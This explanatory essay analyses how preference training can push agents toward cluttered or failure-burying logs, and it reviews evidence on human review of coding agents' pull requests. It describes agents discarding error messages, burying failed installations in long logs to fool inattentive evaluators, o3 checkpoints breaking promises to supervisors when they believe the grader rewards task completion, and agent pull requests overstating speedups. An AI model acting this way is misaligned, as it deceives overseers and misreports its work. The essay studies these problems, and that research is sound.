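
Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator compares two logs, estimates the quality of the work behind each, and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If there are enough comparisons and the same work always produces the same log, a reward model recovers those estimates. It therefore learns how good the work looks to the evaluator. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same choices.

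For one complete run of the agent, s, the true return G(s) is everything the run was worth to the user, less the nuisance of reading the log. The apparent return Gobs(s) is what the evaluator expects it was worth after seeing the log. The difference can go either way:

overestimation(s) = max(0, Gobs(s) − G(s))

underestimation(s) = max(0, G(s) − Gobs(s))

For any run, at most one of these is above zero, and it equals the whole gap. So in every case:

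Gobs(s) − G(s) = overestimation(s) − underestimation(s)

The same equation holds for a policy if we average each term over the runs that the policy produces.

### Looking best without being best

Suppose policy B is really the best, while policy A has a higher apparent return but a lower true return. The gap between apparent and true return must then be larger for A than for B. Replacing each gap with overestimation minus underestimation and rearranging gives:

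[overestimation(A) − overestimation(B)] + [underestimation(B) − underestimation(A)] > 0

If two numbers add up to more than zero, at least one of them must be positive. So, compared with the best policy, A must make the evaluator overrate its work more, underrate it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues use "deceptive inflation" for a policy that raises overestimation and looks better as a result, and "overjustification" for one that lowers underestimation but is worth less to the user. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and leave 45 to discuss what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour on last week. The adviser ends up better informed, but the project suffers.

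### An invented example

Suppose an installation succeeds nine times out of ten, and a success is worth 1 to the user and a failure 0. The agent can leave the log empty whatever the outcome, or print a long log that shows the outcome. Reading the long log lowers the value to the user by 0.2. When the log is empty, a sceptical evaluator thinks there is only a 50% chance that the installation worked.

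| | Silent log | Verbose log |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Apparent return | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average overestimation | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average underestimation | 0.45 | 0 |

Training for approval selects the verbose log, which the evaluator rates 0.2 higher although its true value is 0.2 lower. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to keep the evaluator from underrating it. The extra text is accurate and conceals nothing. It also corrects the evaluator's slight overestimate when the log is silent about a failed installation.

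The choice flips when the evaluator's confidence in a silent log reaches 0.7. Above that, silence looks better than the verbose log. In general, clutter pays whenever

chance of success − evaluator's confidence in silence > cost of reading

When the reading penalty is small, slight mistrust is enough to produce the long log. With a penalty of 0.05, an evaluator who was 84% confident would still get it, although the true chance is 90%.

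An evaluator who knew the agent's record would put the chance at 90%, and the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, average apparent return equals average true return. They call that case unrealistic, and it is hardest to achieve during training, when the policy keeps changing.

The evaluator in this model deducts points for all the time spent reading, so the usual explanation, that raters don't count the reader's time, doesn't apply. Long logs would still score higher on average. A developer who deducted more than a further 0.2 for long logs would restore the silent log, but would be penalising information that the evaluator had good reason to want.

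A single trustworthy line reading "NumPy installed" would be better than either option. The example doesn't include one, and a language model may not be able to produce a trustworthy one in practice, because it writes the line itself. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on what happened, so their agent can hide a failure but can't invent a success. They mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely reports that the assets are growing, but they leave that problem out.

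The example also leaves out anything the user could do after learning that an installation failed. As *RLHS* (2025) points out, Lang and colleagues' model stops at the end of the interaction and doesn't count what happens to the user afterwards. One installation in ten fails, so the verbose log is better for the user overall if learning of a failure saves them more than 2, twice the value of a success. Some apparent clutter may therefore be the right choice.

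### The figures in the paper

The NumPy example in the paper is harsher because the agent can also skip the installation. The paper's formulas imply that, once Python is installed, a quiet success adds 5 to the reward, a verbose success adds 5 minus a nuisance penalty r, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and skipping adds nothing. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, the installation succeeds half the time and r is 1. The table shows each policy's value and how it looks to an evaluator who assumes a 10% or a 90% chance that the agent installed NumPy when the log doesn't mention it.

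| | True value | Apparent value, 10% trust | Apparent value, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The distrustful evaluator gets a long log, and the trusting one gets no NumPy. With p for the chance of success, the switch comes at a trust level of

q = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

which is 0.3 here. In the invented example, enough trust brought the best policy back. In this one no level of trust does, because skipping always looks better than installing quietly. Both can leave the same log, but an attempted installation sometimes fails, and the failure shows.

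The skipping policy also shows a weakness in the definitions. According to Lang and colleagues' results, it is both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It counts as overjustification because quiet installation leads the trusting evaluator to underrate the agent a little, by 0.25 on average, while skipping doesn't, and skipping is worth less. But an agent that did nothing and printed nothing hasn't justified anything, so overjustification in this technical sense includes cases with no extra information.

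The behavior doesn't have to involve text either. In a second example, the agent installs drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on such cards. It can discard any error messages by adding a few characters to the command. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure will mark the agent down for stopping. Training then selects a policy that attempts the installation, leaves any error messages visible, and usually fails. This policy is worth 3.5 less than stopping, and its only advantage is that it shows the agent isn't hiding anything.

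When CUDA is worth attempting, the evaluator gets honest logs only by being very suspicious of silent ones. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, the agent hides its errors unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden error.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds with a simulated evaluator and a reward model trained on its choices. The agent's behaviour switched where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy example, where the theory predicted skipping but the agent kept the verbose log. The experiment used no language model or human participants, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

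As a remedy, they tested training that accounts for what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. In the NumPy example, this led the agent to install quietly at both levels of trust. In one of the two CUDA cases, the agent still hid errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the evaluator's choices can't reveal a separate value for each behavior. Developers would also need to know the beliefs of real evaluators, which differ from person to person. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which builds on this work, describes ordinary preference training as using the wrong model of those beliefs and hoping for the best.

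### A reader who misses things

This model only partly captures information overload. The long log is a nuisance, but the evaluator reads all of it and draws the right conclusion. A real reader of several thousand lines may miss the one that matters, and adding that possibility to the model changes the result.

Suppose the agent can now report the outcome in one line, which the reader always takes in, or in a long log, which costs 0.2 to read and in which the reader misses the outcome half the time. A reader who misses it falls back on the agent's record and assumes a 90% chance of success. The apparent returns are then:

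| | One line | Long log |
|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | 1 | 0.75 |
| Installation failed | 0 | 0.25 |

A policy that knows the outcome when it writes the report scores best with one line for successes and a long log for failures. Its average apparent return is 0.925, against 0.9 for always writing one line, and its true return is 0.88. This is deceptive inflation, and half of the failures go unnoticed. The reader doesn't have to be gullible, since 90% is the agent's actual success rate. The long log pays for failures whenever

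chance of missing the outcome × confidence when it is missed > cost of reading

In this case, burying a failure is advantageous if the reader misses the outcome more than about 22% of the time. A reader who skims also spends less effort on the log, which lowers the right-hand side and increases that advantage.

The sketch departs from the paper's assumption that the same work always leads to the same observation. A reader may notice a line one time and miss it the next, so the reward model may not recover the apparent return exactly. The equation linking overestimation and underestimation still holds on average.

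The same desire for approval can lead a model to fill a log with accurate evidence of good work or with material that hides bad work, depending on whether long text informs the evaluator or exhausts them.

### From a difference in score to a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such differences in score change what a model writes. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but their main theorem covers any measurable trait of an answer, including length. For a trait g, a reward r and optimisation strength β (the inverse of the penalty weight λ from the reward formula), the fully trained policy differs from the starting model by:

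change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

Both terms on the right describe the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to earn the highest scores. The formula has no term for the policy's knowledge of the evaluator or its goals toward them.

In the example with the inattentive reader, suppose the starting model writes a long log half the time, whatever the outcome. With β at 10, a score difference of 0.25 is enough that a model trained to the optimum writes long logs for about 92% of failures and about 8% of successes, which looks like a cover-up.

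The size of the change also depends on how varied the starting model's behaviour is. If it wrote long logs for only 1% of failures, the same training would raise that to about 11%. If it never wrote long logs for failures, this kind of training could not raise the rate.

To test whether reward models favour sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user had suggested something false. Half the answers agreed with the user and half corrected them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several new answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. This supports the idea that selecting for high reward amplifies the reward model's preferences, but the researchers didn't run the test for length.

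Their theory also implies that the win rates usually reported in studies of length may not predict whether optimisation makes answers longer. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, the direction of change under weak optimisation depends on the average log-odds of preferring the longer answer, so a few strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 58% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 3% of the time in the tenth, where it rambles. The longer answer wins about 52% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so weak optimisation would make answers a little shorter.

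Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest deduction that keeps sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level, and apply it only where the user is mistaken. The equivalent for logs would be a deduction of 0.25 for long reports of failed installations. But a developer who knew which installations had failed could reward success directly and would not need the deduction.

### Deception with and without intent

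Whether these policies deceive anyone depends on the definition of deception. Lang and colleagues take theirs from *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), where a system is deceptive if it regularly leads others to believe false things and this serves some end other than telling the truth. The system doesn't need to have beliefs or goals of its own. Park, Goldstein and colleagues argue that it is hard to say whether an AI system literally has either, and that a pattern of behaviour that spreads false beliefs is dangerous either way.

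By that definition, the accurate verbose log isn't deceptive, since nobody ends up believing anything false, but the policy that writes long logs for failures is. A policy that pads all its reports equally is harder to classify, because its padding helps it win approval and its readers miss failures too, even though it doesn't treat failures differently from successes.

Biologists and psychologists who study animals make a similar distinction. According to *Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2020), they call a signal functionally deceptive if it misleads others, and intentionally deceptive only if beliefs or desires guide it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also bases its definition on research on animal signals.

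In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition that requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the target must accept something false, and the deceiver must not act as though it were true. Here, a system believes a statement if it acts as though the statement is true and would act differently if it observed that the statement was false.

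Intention can also be tested through behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates this with a defender who may be strong or weak and an attacker who attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender always stands firm, even when weak. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy of retreating when weak. The defender therefore stands firm in order to keep the attacker away, which means that it intends this outcome.

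For the logs, the test is whether the agent would still write at length if the evaluator were certain to believe that the installation had worked. An agent that always picked the highest-scoring policy would not, because the long log would then only lower its score by 0.2. By this test, the agent would be intending to mislead in the burying example. In the first example it would also be trying to influence the evaluator's belief, but the belief it intended to produce would be accurate.

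It is hard to decide whether to treat the training process or the finished policy as the agent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests intention by fixing an outcome and checking whether the agent adapts its behaviour. The training process adapts, since retraining with an evaluator that always responds favourably would remove the long logs. The finished policy may not adapt, because it may have learned to write long logs after failures and keep doing so even for a reader who already knows the result. In that case, training creates an incentive to bury failures, but the model need not aim to bury them.

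Some would still call that intent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites a legal account on which a person intends a result if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This account doesn't require planning, so a trained habit could arguably qualify, since the reward stands in for the want and training strengthened the act because it produced the reward. The paper concedes that this may stretch the notion of belief too far. It probably does for an agent that can't represent its reader at all, but a large language model might well be able to represent its reader.

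Calling every gain from an evaluator's limited view deceptive causes practical problems. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate Lang and colleagues' result as an inequality. A worse policy looks best only if its evaluation error (apparent minus true return) exceeds the best policy's by at least the difference in their true returns. They call this a deceptive advantage. In the first invented example, the verbose log has an error of zero and the silent log an error of −0.4, so the advantage comes entirely from the evaluator underrating honest, quiet work.

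Li and colleagues' remedy is to train a second model, a monitor, that reads the full record and is rewarded for exposing deception. In tests on small open models, this reduced deception more than competing methods did. But a long, accurate log contains no deception to expose, so the agent would not be penalized and its logs would stay just as long.

### What would reveal intent

A simple first check is whether reports get longer after bad news. A general reward for length would lengthen reports of success and failure alike, while a policy trying to prove good work to a sceptic should write more after good news. In the first example, the sceptical evaluator values a long log at 0.8 and silence at 0.5, so an agent that could choose after seeing the outcome would print the long log after a success and stay silent after a failure. Lang and colleagues found the same behaviour in another example,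 where the policy hides bad luck and gives up some reward to reveal good luck.

If a model wrote longer reports about its failures, it might be burying them, but the length wouldn't show that it meant to. Seeking approval from inattentive readers is enough to produce the pattern, and uncertainty might be too, since models asked for a short answer have tended to write more when unsure. Looking inside the model hasn't settled such questions either. The probe that detected a planted sleeper agent did hardly better than chance on Wen and colleagues' preference-trained model.

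A better test changes only what the model believes about its reader. If its reports of failures get shorter once it believes that the evaluator will learn the outcome from an independent check, they were long partly because the evaluator did not know the outcome. If they stay long, habit is the more likely explanation.

Telling the model in its prompt about the check may not work. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested.

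In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) avoided this by further training two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

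Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's behavior had come to depend more on what it believed the grader rewards. A model can therefore begin with habits that happen to earn reward and later act on beliefs about what earns it.

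Even the late result doesn't establish an intent to deceive. Højmark and colleagues measure whether beliefs about the grader guide behaviour, and a model could follow those beliefs by writing a long but accurate log. They also didn't include length among the three coding-style features they tested. Researchers could apply their method to the cluttered log by teaching one copy of a model that graders verify every installation automatically and another that graders only read the report, then comparing how much each writes after a failure.

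## Reviewing the work of coding agents

Real coding agents also report their work to people, usually in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program with a written description of what it does. A colleague reads the change and comments on or approves it, and someone then merges it into the program. Companies and open-source projects keep records of these steps, so researchers can measure how reviewers cope when agents produce more than they can check.

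### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for coding tools without limiting their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

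The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. How much of this increase the AI tools caused is less certain. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and adjusted for company-wide changes in each month, they estimated an increase of about 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave smaller and statistically weaker effects.

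Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

### Fewer comments, more approvals

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests at first and 21% by the end, and approved about half without comment throughout. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

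A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. Still, the number of reviews with comments stayed at three a month while the load doubled, as we would expect from people with a fixed amount of attention. A developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

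Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and drew about 9% more human comments. The backlog appeared to clear only because fewer pull requests went through careful review. The 90th-percentile completion time for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For those that received a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

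Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across the code repositories of 224 organisations working on AI, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the figure for human work. Agents' work may therefore be reviewed more often, but with fewer comments per line.

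### What flat revert rates can show

The company's merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, and it counts against the prediction that thinner review would immediately cause a lot of broken software.

One possible explanation is that human comments did more than catch bugs. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations on open-source projects. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their opening comments were questions about what the code was for or why it was written that way. More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. If automated reviewers caught defects about as well as people had, the company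 may mainly have lost shared understanding of its code, which reverts don't measure.

However, a revert happens only if someone notices an error and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests that they were more active in general rather than fixing problems from the merged change.

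That check misses bugs that a colleague fixed and bugs that surfaced after its longest window of two weeks. It also compares AI-authored changes with other changes from the same month. If overloaded reviewers let more errors through in both kinds of change, the comparison would show no difference.

Running the merged code is a better test. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had made to speed up software. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests did not cover.

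Reviewers can miss mistakes in short changes too. In another case that Qi and colleagues describe, a project's owner merged a 19-line change four minutes after opening it. The change was supposed to store some audio data for reuse, but it never stored the data.

### More items or longer ones

A reviewer's load can grow because there are more pull requests or because each one is longer. There are more because coding agents make them easy to produce. They may be longer because models tend to write too much, which preference training can encourage.

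In He and colleagues' data, the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. If pull requests had kept their earlier average size of about 247 lines, the increase in their number alone would have raised the total to about 11,000. By this rough estimate, more than three-quarters of the extra code came from more pull requests rather than longer ones.

The median length of a pull request rose from 35 lines to 61. Some of the increase was probably extra work, since developers were shipping more features and fixes. But the number of files per pull request stayed the same, and He and colleagues suggest that the added lines "may reflect more verbose AI-generated code". They could not measure how much the added lines accomplished.

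The two kinds of growth affect a reviewer differently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer has one hour a day, reads 250 words a minute, and needs two minutes to check the claims in a 300-word report. The table shows what share of the day's reports the reviewer can get through.

| Reports per day | Reading only | Reading and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reports of 300 words | 100% | 94% |
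| 20 reports of 900 words, the extra words padding | 83% | 54% |
| 20 reports of 900 words, with three times as many claims | 83% | 31% |
| 60 reports of 300 words | 83% | 31% |

The last three rows each contain 18,000 words. Padding does less damage than extra reports because it contains nothing to check, but only if the reader can recognise it. A reader who can't has to check everything, and is no better off than with sixty separate reports.

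### Do longer pull requests fare worse?

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises research on human programmers in which reviewers found fewer defects in large changes and wrote less useful comments on them. Studies of agents usually measure whether a change was merged. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. Size is less strongly linked to how long merging took. In *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025), the correlation between lines changed and time to merge was at most 0.38 for any type of optimisation. Large changes also tend to come from harder tasks, so none of these findings isolates the effect of length.

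Time to merge is a poor measure of review because a fast merge may mean either that the change was easy to review or that nobody reviewed it. In open-source projects, the person running an agent often merges its work. Qi and colleagues found 306 such cases, of which 209 were merged within an hour, almost all without human comment.

Pull request descriptions are a better place to look for verbosity than code, because they are ordinary prose. In Qi and colleagues' sample of 1,262 performance fixes, the median description was 271 words for rejected pull requests and 97 for merged ones. But within the work of each of the three main agents, rejected pull requests did not have longer descriptions than accepted ones. Length depended mostly on which agent wrote the description. OpenAI's Codex wrote about 40 words and had 73% of its fixes accepted, while GitHub's Copilot typically wrote nearly 400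 words and had 50% accepted. Acceptance depended more on the project's history with agents than on length.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents and found that well-structured descriptions were associated with faster responses and decisions. Half of Codex's pull requests were closed or merged within about a minute, while Copilot's median was 13 hours. But the study measured structure by counting headings and list items per thousand characters, so a very short description with two headings scores as highly structured. Brevity, or some other feature of Codex's pull requests, could explain the result just as well. The researchers also warn that differences in tasks and projects may be responsible.

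Reviewers want more than shorter text. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. They were willing to review AI-written changes that came with a clear reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for the result. Without these, even a correct change takes a lot of work to review, because the reviewer has to reconstruct what is missing.

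AI reviewers also give developers more to read. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 54,700 review comments by AI agents and found that developers were less likely to act on long, complex ones. A ready-made code suggestion was the best predictor that developers would act on a comment. Long comments may concern harder or more debatable problems, so their length may not be what put developers off. In Zhong and colleagues' data, AI comments were also harder to read than human ones, averaging about 43 on a 100-point scale of reading ease, compared with 67 to 73. Projects adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of those from people.

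### Where an agent's length comes from

How much a coding agent writes depends on its developer's standing instructions as well as its training. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares these instructions across eleven coding systems. Mistral used to begin its instructions with a warning that users complained the agent was too verbose, and now tells the agent that most tasks need fewer than 150 words of prose. Anthropic has tested numerical limits in internal versions of Claude Code, including a maximum of 100 words for the summary at the end of a turn. Versions for external users contain only general guidance.

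Such instructions suggest that the underlying models write more than developers want. A length bias learned in preference training could explain this, but so could the example answers the models were trained to imitate or the documentation in their original training text.

None of these studies isolates the effect of preference training on reviewers. To do that, researchers would need to build agents from the same model with and without a length correction, give them the same tasks, and count the errors that reviewers missed. A company could more easily test the effect of length alone by randomly setting its agent to write short or long descriptions and recording how many known errors reviewers caught.

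### Long documents between colleagues

The best-known evidence from outside programming is a survey on "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but has little substance. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab questioned 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. Coacci (2025) reported in Fortune that about 40% had received workslop in the previous month. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*.

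BetterUp sells a platform that it presents as a solution to this problem, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The figures also depend on people's memories and their own judgement of what counted as workslop.

The survey doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of missing content either. AB magazine, in an article quoting a BetterUp researcher, describes workslop as often too long, hard to read or lacking important context, and reports that employees spent nearly two hours dealing with each instance. At 250 words a minute, a person could read 30,000 words in two hours, far more than an ordinary memo or slide deck contains. Most of that time must have gone on something other than a first reading, such as asking the sender what was meant or redoing the work. A shorter memo with the same gaps would have saved only a few minutes.
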